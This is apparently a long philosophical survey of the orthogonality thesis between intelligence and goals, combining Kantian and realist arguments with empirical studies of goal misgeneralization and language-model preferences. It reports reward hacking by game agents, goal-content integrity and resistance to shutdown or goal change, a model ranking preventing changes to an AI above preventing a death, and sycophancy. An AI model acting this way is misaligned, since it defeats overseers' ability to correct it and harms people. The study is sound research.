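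A relational view of meaning supports this reply. In Putnam's thought experiment, the thirsty woman on Earth wants the liquid that she and the people around her call water. Studying chemistry will change how she thinks about water, but she will still want the same liquid, because her desire is connected with the water itself. A critic who accepts (1) for Putnam's reasons therefore has a reason to reject the semiotic argument for (2). That argument also proves too much, because if every change in a sign's relations changed the goal, even learning a new bus timetable could give her different goals.

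The same critique includes a separate argument about curiosity. An agent with a fixed goal has to divide its time between pursuing the goal and learning about the world. Learning is therefore supposed to be the only final goal that is fully compatible with every level of intelligence. But an agent can also value learning as a means. Suppose that a paperclip maker has an old machine that makes 5 paperclips a day and a new one that it has never tried. There is a 0.2 chance that the new machine makes 20 a day, and otherwise it makes none. For a single day, the old machine is better, because the new one makes only 4 on average. But if the agent has ten days, it can try the new machine on the first day and go back to the old one if it fails. It can then expect

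0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 45 = 76

paperclips, compared with 50 if it never experiments. It will try the new machine even though it does not care about knowledge for its own sake.

This calculation is possible because the agent knows what it might discover. An agent that has no idea what it will find has a much harder time judging the value of exploring, and designers often give programs an extra reward for it. This practice is a reason to expect curiosity in agents that people train, so it bears on the likelihood reading. It does not show that curiosity must be a final goal, and an agent that did have curiosity as a final goal could still have other, very strange final goals.

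### When the agent's concepts change

An observer can keep the description of a goal fixed only as long as the concepts in it still make sense. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) examines what happens when they stop making sense. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. If an agent's goal is defined in one ontology and the agent adopts a better one, what the goal requires may become unclear. A missionary who wants to save souls faces such a crisis if she becomes convinced that there are no souls.

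De Blanc suggested finding a translation between the old and new models that best preserves how their states behave, then using it to transfer the old values to the new model. But more than one translation can be reasonable. Suppose an agent divides objects into paperclips, which always hold paper, and other things, which never do. It gives each paperclip a value of 1 and everything else 0. It then discovers plastic clips that hold paper 70 per cent of the time. It could count each one as seven-tenths of a paperclip, or it could count each one as a paperclip because that is the old category it resembles more. Offered either eight steel clips or ten plastic ones, the agent would choose the steel clips under the first translation and the plastic ones under the second.

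| Translation | Eight steel clips | Ten plastic clips | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By degree | 8 | 7 | Steel |
| By nearest category | 8 | 10 | Plastic |

The old goal does not determine which translation is correct. Saying that the agent still wants paperclips does not help, because the question is whether plastic clips count. A designer could tell the agent in advance to choose the translation with the smallest mismatch, but there are many ways to measure mismatch, and choosing one seems to be a further decision about what to value.

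A defender can answer that many everyday concepts remain usable after such discoveries. Botanists do not recognise weeds as a natural group of plants, but they can still weed a garden. An agent that thought about the world in terms of quantum fields might find paperclips a very unnatural category and still be able to recognise and make them. The problem is serious only when the new ontology leaves it unclear what the agent should do, as with the plastic clips, or leaves nothing for the goal to be about, as with the souls.

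This argument comes closer than the others to what (2) requires. An agent acquires its concepts partly through its dealings with the world, and they help determine both what it wants and how much it can understand, so improving its concepts can disturb its goals. The argument also rules out some combinations of intelligence and goals, since an agent that knows there are no souls cannot sensibly plan to save them.

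But the excluded goals depend on false beliefs, and the possibility reading can treat them as exceptions. That reading does not require an agent to keep the same goal while it learns. A designer who knew about plastic clips from the start could build one very intelligent agent that valued only steel clips and another that valued both kinds equally. The argument threatens the strong reading more, because an agent becoming more intelligent might have trouble keeping its goal, or building a successor that shared it, even if the goal was easy to pursue. This is no reason to expect its values to become more humane. The agent that learns about plastic clips has to decide whether they count as paperclips, and neither answer would make it care about people.

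## Kantian arguments that reason constrains ends

An agent that acquires new concepts may have to revise its goals, but the new goals need not be any kinder. Kantians think reason can do more, because a rational agent has to choose suitable ends as well as effective means, and other people limit which ends are suitable. If good planning depended on this broader kind of rationality, a highly intelligent agent could not have just any final goal, even if it had no body to maintain.

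### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant uses "imperative" for a command of reason to a being that might not obey it. A hypothetical imperative states what someone must do given an end she has. If she wants to cross a river, she must find a boat or a bridge, but the command no longer applies if she decides to stay. Kant bases these imperatives on the principle that whoever wills an end also wills, so far as she is rational, the necessary means within her power.

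Some hypothetical imperatives concern skill, and these apply whether or not the end is good. Kant's example is a doctor who wants to cure a man and a poisoner who wants to kill him. The instructions each follows are equally good if they reliably achieve his purpose. Kant therefore accepts something close to the orthogonality thesis for skill, since the ability the doctor and the poisoner share is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence.

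A categorical imperative applies to people regardless of what they want. Kant thinks there is only one, which he states in several ways. One version requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Suppose a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, so he cannot will that everyone follow his principle and still expect his promise to get him the money. Another version, which *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* quotes, requires people to treat humanity as an end and "never merely as a means". Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends and pursue them rationally.

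For Kant, an end is acceptable only if a person can pursue it while respecting other rational beings. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he adds that everyone ought to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would lack the second and would treat people as raw material or obstacles.

For Kant, then, whether an end is justified depends on a relation, but a different relation from the one enactivists describe. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it, but the lender limits what the borrower may do even if the borrower will never need him again. Enactivists also want to explain what it is to have a goal, whereas Kant asks whether a goal is justified. The borrower has the goal of getting the money even though he is wrong to pursue it dishonestly. Kant's ethics therefore gives little support to premise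 (1), that relations to the environment constitute an agent's goals. To threaten orthogonality, a Kantian has to show that an agent with unacceptable ends would also be worse at reasoning about means.

### Korsgaard on taking the means

Most philosophers agree that reason requires people to take the means to their ends, and they argue about whether it also requires morality or prudence. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, an essay that first appeared in 1997, asks why even the uncontroversial requirement is binding. Her argument against the Humean answer goes roughly as follows:

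1. A requirement can guide someone only if she could fail to meet it.
2. If a person's end is just whatever she wants most when she acts, she cannot fail to pursue it.
3. So she can fail to take the means only if she stays committed to an end even when she wants something else more.
4. Being committed to an end involves thinking that she ought to pursue it.
5. So nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless there are also norms about which ends to have.

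A man with toothache keeps cancelling his dental appointment because he dreads the drill. If his end is whatever he wants most, then his end when he cancels is to avoid the drill, and cancelling achieves it. He fails to take the means to his end only if treating the tooth is still his end when he cancels. For Korsgaard, it can be, because he has committed himself to it. She concludes that instrumental reason, like morality, gets its authority from autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by principles that one gives oneself. She also argues that rationalists who treat the instrumental principle as a truth that reason discovers cannot explain why discovering it would move anyone to act.

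Step 4 is open to doubt. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that people have a capacity for choice that beliefs and desires do not fully explain. But he denies that choosing an end means endorsing it. A man may be committed to an affair that he thinks is wrong, and he may plan it well, with careful timing and a convincing alibi, or bungle it. Wallace calls skill in such planning "cleverness".

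Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, defends the Humean side by denying that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. Rationalists argue that Humeans already accept this norm, which does not depend on desire, and so have no principled ground for refusing others. *Against All Reason?* sets two conditions for such a norm: it must be reasonable to expect agents to follow it, and possible for them to violate it. Finlay examines several versions, including Korsgaard's, and finds none that meets both conditions. The man with toothache, for example, cannot violate a norm of pursuing what he wants most. If the norm is instead to pursue an end that he no longer wants enough to act on, it is less clear why anyone should expect him to comply. Finlay ultimately explains people's reasons for taking the means by their desires.

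Even if Korsgaard's conclusion is correct, it doesn't obviously exclude strange ends. A stamp collector may hold herself to completing a set and feel she has let herself down when she misses an auction. A machine could hold itself to making paperclips in the same way, and would then have a norm about ends. To rule this out, Korsgaard needs her argument from *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). There she argues that people treat their ends as worth pursuing because they have chosen them, so they must value their own capacity to choose, and consistency then requires them to value it in others. Critics often reply that an egoist can consistently value only his own capacity, because it is his. Korsgaard answers that reasons, like the words of a language, cannot be private. This is the most relational part of her view, since it makes having reasons depend on being able to share them with others.

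None of this shows that an agent with bad ends must plan badly. Korsgaard explains why people who fail to take the means to their ends are at fault, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about what systems can do. A chess program can find the moves that lead to checkmate whether or not any norm requires it to.

### The shmagent

Korsgaard could answer that a chess program does not really act. She is a constitutivist, meaning she thinks some norms bind every agent because accepting them is part of being an agent. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objects to constitutivism by imagining a "shmagent", which lacks whatever is essential to agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. If told that it cannot be an agent without accepting the moral law, the shmagent can ask why it should care about being an agent. Similarly, someone who moves his bishops like rooks is not playing chess, but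 that alone gives him no reason to play chess instead of his own game.

Constitutivists often reply that people cannot give up agency as they can give up chess. Anyone who asks whether there is a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons and ready to act on them, so only an agent can ask the question. This is a good reply to someone who raises it. But *The Shmagency Question* (2015) contends that both sides have mistaken the source of the authority of agency's norms, and so philosophers have considerably overestimated the objection. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that being an agent could give someone genuine reasons to act even if she had no reason to be an agent. Similarly, a father has duties to his daughter even if he had no reason to become a parent.

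These replies may save constitutivism, but they do not help much against the orthogonality thesis. They concern what agents have reason to do, and a machine could turn the world into paperclips without asking whether it had any reason to be an agent. Even if a Kantian proved that the machine was only a shmagent, it would be just as dangerous, and it would still be an agent in Bostrom's sense.

A Kantian critic of orthogonality therefore faces a dilemma. If only beings that accept the moral law are agents, some very capable planners may not be agents, and the argument does not apply to them. If every capable planner is an agent, the poisoner is one too, and his agency does not seem to depend on accepting the moral law. The critic could avoid this dilemma by showing that planning above a certain level requires agency in the first sense. This would be a Kantian version of premise (2), that whatever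 fixes an agent's goals also limits its intelligence.

### Hume and Kant on superintelligence

David Chalmers brought Hume and Kant into the debate about superintelligence in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). According to Müller and Cannon, who cite Chalmers, Kant holds that more rational or intelligent beings will have better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, and Hume denies this. "Rational" suits Kant's view better than "intelligent", because he thought that ordinary people could recognise their duty without being clever, and that a scoundrel's cool head makes him more dangerous.

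In *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, Tim Mulgan presents Kantians as believing that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. He grants that this may not apply to every superintelligence, because a "myopic machine" could be extremely good at manipulating the world to satisfy its desires without being rational in Kant's sense. This concedes the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that an agent be possible for nearly every combination of goal and intelligence.

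Mulgan is mainly concerned with machines designed to be friendly. He thinks that a machine could reliably benefit people only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals that can fail and relationships that can go badly. Such a machine would have to be a rational agent, and if Kant is right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. This might happen as the machine seeks knowledge, which is useful for almost any goal. In trying to understand the universe, it might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and abandon its old aims. Mulgan warns that humans might not matter to such a purpose, so trying to build a friendly machine could turn out worse than leaving superintelligence to its own desires.

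This is a useful warning against assuming that shared values would be human ones. But Mulgan offers the route only as a possibility, and Humeans dispute its last step, since a machine could learn of a cosmic purpose and go on making paperclips. A commenter on his post also objects to his account of Kant, arguing that the categorical imperative is purely formal and does not direct anyone towards a particular end. If so, even perfectly rational Kantian agents might share limits on how they treat one another and otherwise want quite different things.

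### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon also appeal to the ability to stand back from a goal and ask whether it is worth having, though their objection does not depend on Kant's ethics. They think the case for existential risk from AI relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". The claim that people would lose control of a superintelligence assumes general intelligence, something like a human mind with much more ability, while the claim that it could have any goal assumes only instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon accept each claim under its own meaning of "intelligence" but see problems with each under the other meaning.

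| Kind of intelligence | Could it go with any goal? | Would it threaten humanity's existence? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Yes | Doubtful |
| General | Doubtful | Yes |

Müller and Cannon explain the difference by comparing a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep deciding what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child may similarly decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. A chess program never reconsiders the point of playing in this way, so Müller and Cannon doubt that it could threaten anybody.

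Others reply that a chess machine could become dangerous by realising that it would win more often with more computing power, or if its opponents were dead. Müller and Cannon answer that such a machine would already be reasoning about things outside the game. They imagine a greatly improved Go program that can work out that bribing its opponent would help it win, and that it cannot win if someone switches it off. They ask why it could not also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to allow the first kind of reasoning but not the second.

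The line is less arbitrary than they suggest, because bribery and survival both affect whether the program wins. Häggström (2021) bases his reply on this point in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals, since otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. But to decide whether to switch from making paperclips to preserving ecosystems, it needs some standard for comparing the two goals. While it is deciding, its goal is still paperclips, so it will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always mean keeping the goal it has.

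Häggström also considers whether the Go program could come to believe that killing all humans has "negative utility". He argues that greater intelligence would make it reject this sentence, because for a program that cares only about Go, negative utility means winning fewer games, and killing everyone need not have that effect. This reading is strange, because the program could understand what other people mean by "negative utility" without redefining it, just as an atheist can understand what a priest means by "sin". Häggström's argument is stronger when he gives the sentence a meaning that does not depend on the program's goal, for example that killing everyone would leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering, since the program could see that this is true and still not care.

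The disagreement is partly about who gets to define "intelligence". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that it is a thick concept, like Putnam's "cruel", so any definition involves a choice about which abilities are worth having. For example, one proposed test for advanced AI is whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A machine could pass this test without questioning the worth of money. If it could also outwit the people who tried to stop it, it would be dangerous whether or not it counted as generally intelligent. The case for existential risk therefore doesn't depend on calling such machines intelligent, as long as machines can acquire dangerous abilities without acquiring decent goals.

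### Moral ability without a moral motive

Müller and Cannon consider repairing the case for existential risk by assuming that the machine sees that its goals are wrong but has no motive to change them. They think this would be a new assumption that needs its own defence, and that with it the case would no longer need orthogonality. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that the orthogonality thesis already allows for such a machine, because it separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might answer questions about what people ought to do better than anyone else, and write excellent papers on ethics, while wanting only paperclips.

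In a summary of his paper, Dung explains why such a machine would not normally change its goals. A footballer who wants her team to win has a reason not to stop wanting this, because she might then join the other side. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and lists it among the instrumental goals that most agents would share. He recognises exceptions, but in each one the agent's existing goals give it the reason to change. An agent may adopt a new goal so that others will trust its promises, or because it already wants to become more compassionate. It may also delete part of a goal that takes too much memory to store. If a rule about green paperclips takes up memory worth 5 paperclips a year, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of gaining the agent 100, it brings in an average of only 0.1 paperclips a year, so the agent does better without it.

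Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to other features depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. The history of physics may also seem to support the hypothesis, because very few of the great scientists of the 1930s supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg stayed in Germany. If Railton is right, a highly intelligent system would probably have moral abilities, and it would be hard to remove them without damaging its other abilities.

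Dung notes that this is compatible with the thesis as Bostrom states it, and again answers that moral ability does not supply a moral motive. That answer is not quite sufficient here, because the main thing psychopaths lack is concern for others. If this lack impairs their learning in general, Railton's hypothesis links intelligence to motives as well as to moral knowledge. But the evidence comes from human brains, which use the same emotions to learn about danger and about other people's pain. It bears more on the likelihood reading, which concerns the goals that real training would produce, than on what is possible.

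People do reconsider their final goals, which is an obvious difficulty for Dung. He suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But a man who leaves the priesthood after losing his faith seems to have given up something he pursued for its own sake. Dung also suggests that humans and machines may differ, because the process that gives many AI systems their goals is separate from their reasoning. That is more plausible, but it makes his defence depend on facts about how people build machines.

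### Whether an autonomous AI would reassess its goal

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that assuming a fixed final goal is a mistake. Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can operate without human guidance. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, close to Kant's idea of giving oneself the law. A fully autonomous agent would decide for itself what its goal or principle of action should be. Totschnig points out that assembly-line machines need carefully prepared surroundings to work reliably, whereas engineers now want machines that can cope without them.

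In the abstract of *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig says that a general AI "may very well come to modify its final goal" as its understanding of the world develops. The reason is that an agent has to understand its goal to pursue it in unfamiliar conditions. A machine told to make people healthy needs some idea of what health is, and that idea will change as the machine learns about disability, old age and grief. A commentary of the same title adds that, on Totschnig's account, the system's values would control how it changed its goals.

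Defenders of orthogonality can say that these values were the final goal all along. Häggström took this line when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it switched to ecosystems for that reason, its goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is consistent, but it can be given about any change of goal, so it makes the claim that final goals are stable unfalsifiable. If a young man joins the army for glory and comes to care more about his comrades, it doesn't help to insist that he must have had a hidden goal that required the change.

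A more useful question is where agents that reassess their goals would end up. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, compares an agent's changing goal to a moving point that may eventually settle. If orthogonality holds, the point can settle almost anywhere. If there is one correct morality that every intelligent agent comes to follow, the point can settle in only one place. There might also be a limited number of resting places, with an agent's starting point determining which one it reaches. Totschnig gives reasons to expect agents' goals to change, but these do not show that every agent moves towards the same goal, since an agent that gives itself the law might choose a peculiar one.

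### Pain on future Tuesdays

Bostrom's defence against Kantians depends on his distinction between being irrational and being unintelligent. Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays tests this distinction well. The man has no false beliefs. He knows that an operation will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that the names of the days are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as anyone would. Yet he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, and Bostrom answers that the man could still be an excellent planner.

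This is not obvious, because the man undoes his own choices. Suppose he has a mildly painful operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he pays £10 to exchange it for a very painful one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, when the pain is close and he minds it, he pays another £10 to change back. He has spent £20 to end up with the operation he started with. A cleverer man would foresee this and either leave the booking alone or pay on Monday to make the change irreversible, but he would still be planning around his own change of mind.

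But the man's planning fails because his concern changes between Monday and Tuesday, not because he is indifferent to Tuesdays. A second man might never try to avoid Tuesday pain, even while feeling it. He would book the painful operation, go through with it and waste no money. Parfit would presumably think him at least as irrational. Yet he makes no mistake in pursuing his own goals, though his planning would be terrible if his goal were to suffer as little as possible over his whole life. An arbitrary preference therefore need not spoil an agent's planning, although one that keeps reversing may.

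The man who is indifferent to future pain on Tuesdays already knows that the days of the week are arbitrary, so he wouldn't need more intelligence to notice it. If he lacks any knowledge, it is that pain on a Tuesday gives him a reason to avoid it, and only people who believe in objective facts about reasons think this is something he could know.

### Whether moral truths would move a superintelligence

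Moral realists believe in facts of this kind. Some of them expect a superintelligence to discover moral truths as it would discover mathematical truths, which are not about physical objects either, and then to act on them. Häggström points out that this requires three assumptions: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any such agent that learns it will be compelled to follow it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but he admits that his own argument for stable goals is partly circular, since it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed goal like making paperclips.

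The last of the three assumptions is a form of moral internalism, the view that a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motive to do it. Dung reports a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. The share who hold both views could be from about 7 to 41 per cent. If the two views were unrelated, it would be about 0.65 × 0.41, or 27 per cent. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. The survey does not settle who is right, but it shows that few specialists may accept all three assumptions.

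Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh this motivation. A superintelligence might not be normal in the relevant way, or it might want paperclips more than it wants to act morally. Dung therefore grants the strong version, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates, and argues that even this would not make a superintelligence moral.

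He compares the machine to an amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well and is completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists can accept that a professor of ethics could be like this, but they deny that he makes genuine moral judgements. When he says that cruelty is wrong, he is using the word without fully meaning it, or reporting what other people call wrong. Internalism in this form is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it does not predict what intelligent beings will do. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it was not sincere.

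A realist might object that the machine would then lack real moral knowledge, and so would not be a superintelligence, which should exceed humans in every domain. But the machine would still have its skill at prediction and planning, whether or not it counts as a superintelligence. The realist would have to show that lacking moral knowledge makes the machine unable to plan at the highest level, which does not follow from internalism.

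Even if all three assumptions were true, humans might not survive. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that followed this morality might replace humans with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, since human brains produce it inefficiently.

Dung thinks that critics of orthogonality should instead try to show that an agent needs particular goals to acquire certain abilities. He doubts that they can, because reinforcement learning can train a system to do well by almost any measure of reward, including measures its designers chose badly. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of playing the game as intended. But he leaves open whether designers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with an equally wide variety of rewards.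 If they could not, the training that made a system capable would also restrict its goals.

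## How training, selection and context shape the goals of actual AI systems

Whether the training that makes a system capable also restricts its goals is an empirical question, and it is relevant to the likelihood reading of the orthogonality thesis. The two sides disagree about which goals real processes favour and how strongly, but few people on either side think that all goals are equally likely.

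### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, argues that competition will favour agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent. It claims that a paperclip maximiser would have burdens that rivals who wanted intelligence for its own sake would avoid. The maximiser would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics improved. It would also have to keep paperclips as its final goal after discovering that the goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes to its motives that would make it more competitive.

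The essay takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Land, who claims that intelligence tends to increase itself. Land thinks that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating instrumental ones, such as self-preservation and gaining resources. He considers intelligence the most important instrumental value because it improves all the other means.

Human history supports part of this. A means can become an end, as when people enjoy sweet food for its own sake because ancestors who liked it got more calories. The essay adds that an urge to explore the next valley has grown into a wish to map radiation from the early universe. But human goals have spread in many directions, and few of them aim at greater intelligence. The essay also mentions monasteries, birth control and people who ruin their lives over chess.

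How much a paperclip maximiser would suffer from competition depends on what it does with its resources. Suppose that one machine puts everything it earns into improving itself and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another of the same size spends a little on paperclips and grows by 9 per cent. After 100 years, the first will be

(1.10 / 1.09)^100 ≈ 2.5

times as large as the second. But a patient paperclip maximiser would make no paperclips yet. It could make far more of them later by putting everything into growth now, so it would keep up with its rival.

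The essay anticipates this reply and answers that a machine also has to survive unforeseen changes in its own concepts, and that a narrow goal may not survive them. De Blanc's work on such changes shows that the difficulty is real. But a machine that wanted more intelligence would face it too, since "intelligence" is no easier to define than "paperclip" and a mind can grow in many directions.

Selection may not favour intelligence. A commenter on the essay points out that ants are enormously successful, and suggests that if software can copy itself using almost no resources, selection might favour huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs. One reply is that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. The direction of selection also depends on who or what is doing the selecting. At present, that is mostly companies and their customers. Heylighen thinks that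 they select AI systems for usefulness, and that this makes the systems submissive and too eager to please.

Defenders of orthogonality also object that the selection argument rebuts a claim they do not make. The essay concedes the possibility reading and presents itself as an attack on the strong one. But the strong reading concerns how hard it would be for someone who understood intelligence thoroughly to design an agent with a given goal, not which agents would win a contest. Likewise, engineers can build a good steam car even though few people would buy one.

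This objection is correct as far as it goes, although any disadvantages of keeping a narrow goal would also count against the strong reading. The objection also does not address the essay's main target, the expectation that the systems people actually build will become extremely capable while keeping pointless goals. Many forecasts of catastrophe depend on that expectation. Orthogonality does not support it, and Bostrom never suggested that goals were unpredictable. He thinks, for example, that we can predict a system's goal if we know what its designers want it to do and they are competent.

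### Protecting a goal

Bostrom expects goals to last because of goal-content integrity, an agent's instrumental reason to keep the goals it has. A paperclip maximiser that learned its goal was an accident of training would gain no paperclips by giving it up. Bostrom applies this only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will often drop a subgoal when it learns something new. He considers goal-content integrity in a sense even more fundamental than survival for software agents, which could move to another computer or copy themselves. A copy with the same goal would make paperclips just as well as the original.

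This counts against Land's picture, because selection needs variation, and an agent that checked each new version of itself for any change of goal would produce little variation. But an agent can have a reason to protect a goal without being able to do so. Training can alter a network's goals long before the network can represent them, let alone defend them. Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are, and a trained network could be in the same position.

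Protecting a goal also does not protect an agent from its competitors. A machine could keep its goal of making paperclips and still lose to a machine with a different goal. The exception is an agent that gains control of everything early on and so has no competitors left. The essay calls this possibility the real crux. It argues that such an agent would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its descendants, all of which take a great deal of intelligence. These tasks do require intelligence, but the agent could use that intelligence as a means to making paperclips.

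The essay lists findings that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, or self-modifying systems protecting whatever goals they inherit. Nobody has yet run a contest between self-improving machines, but researchers have studied how training and context affect what existing systems pursue.

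### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an early experiment showing how training can leave an agent's goal undetermined. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers later put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran to the end and ignored the coin, though it was still good at avoiding obstacles. This happened much less often when they had varied the coin's position in even a small share of the training levels.

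The agent's goal depended causally on its training levels, but there is no sign that it depended constitutively on the coin's position, since moving the coin did not change what the agent was heading for. The experiment also shows how hard it can be to tell what an agent's goal is. Anyone watching the agent during training would have said that its goal was to get the coin, and even the later tests leave some doubt about whether its goal was to reach the end of the level or just to keep moving right.

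The agent became skilful without acquiring the goal its designers intended, which is the kind of separation that defenders of orthogonality warn about. But the goals it might have had were all ones that earned the reward in training, which is a much narrower range than more or less any goal.

### Whether larger models want the same things

Language models have a much wider range of apparent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and then looked for utilities that would account for the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) with a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

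P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the better one with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84. The better a single set of utilities predicts all the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, the probability of a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the preferences are more than an observer's summary of the answers. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

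The utilities of larger models also resembled one another more closely, even when the models came from different developers. This similarity would count against the likelihood reading if greater capability caused it, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping training text. Pupils who study the same textbook will agree more as they learn it better, which does not show that clever pupils would agree whatever they read. Separating the two explanations would require equally capable models trained on very different texts. For now, the likeliest explanation is that the training data caused the similarity.

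Not all of the shared values were reassuring. Larger models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to accept futures in which their preferences had reversed. This resembles goal-content integrity, but Mazeika and colleagues say the finding does not show that models actively resist such changes. When they retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, even in new scenarios. Further training can therefore considerably change a capable model's preferences, as a defender of orthogonality would expect.

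*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models, covering choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices set aside for testing, so the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found was not limited to the models they studied. But the paper is subtitled "A Utility-Behavior Gap", and such a gap matters for orthogonality because a final goal has to guide what an agent does. A model could rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire without working to bring any of them about.

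### Preferences under pressure

A stricter test of coherence is whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. Someone who would choose a clean river over a new car should also choose an even cleaner river over the same car. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, and counted how often a model's preference for the ladder statement rose or stayed the same at every step up the ladder.

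Across 16 model configurations, this happened in only 59.5 per cent of cases on average. The models understood the ladders, since they preferred the better version in 97.3 per cent of direct comparisons. Coherence did not consistently increase with model size. The table shows results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
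|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is harsh, because the whole ladder fails for a comparison if a model chooses the fourth version 10 times out of 20 and the fifth only 9 times. A smoothly rising curve still fitted the results closely, so the models did respond to how attractive the statements were. The comparison between model sizes is also imperfect, because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which Ajayi and colleagues suspect could make the small ones more coherent. Still, their results cast doubt on the claim that coherent values emerge as models grow, and make it less certain that a utility function fitted to one set of questions describes a model's goals.

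Context adds to this uncertainty. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices while the models wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or had no writing task. In a test that ranked countries on traits such as culture and democracy, changing the task significantly altered one Llama model's rankings in 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the question and 5 per cent for changing how much randomness the model used.

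They then compared 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues had used. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation between contexts of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The relative value of outcomes changed even more. For the median pair, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another, so a model that treated one outcome as twice as valuable as another might elsewhere treat it as almost five times as valuable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them when writing a news article or a Reddit post.

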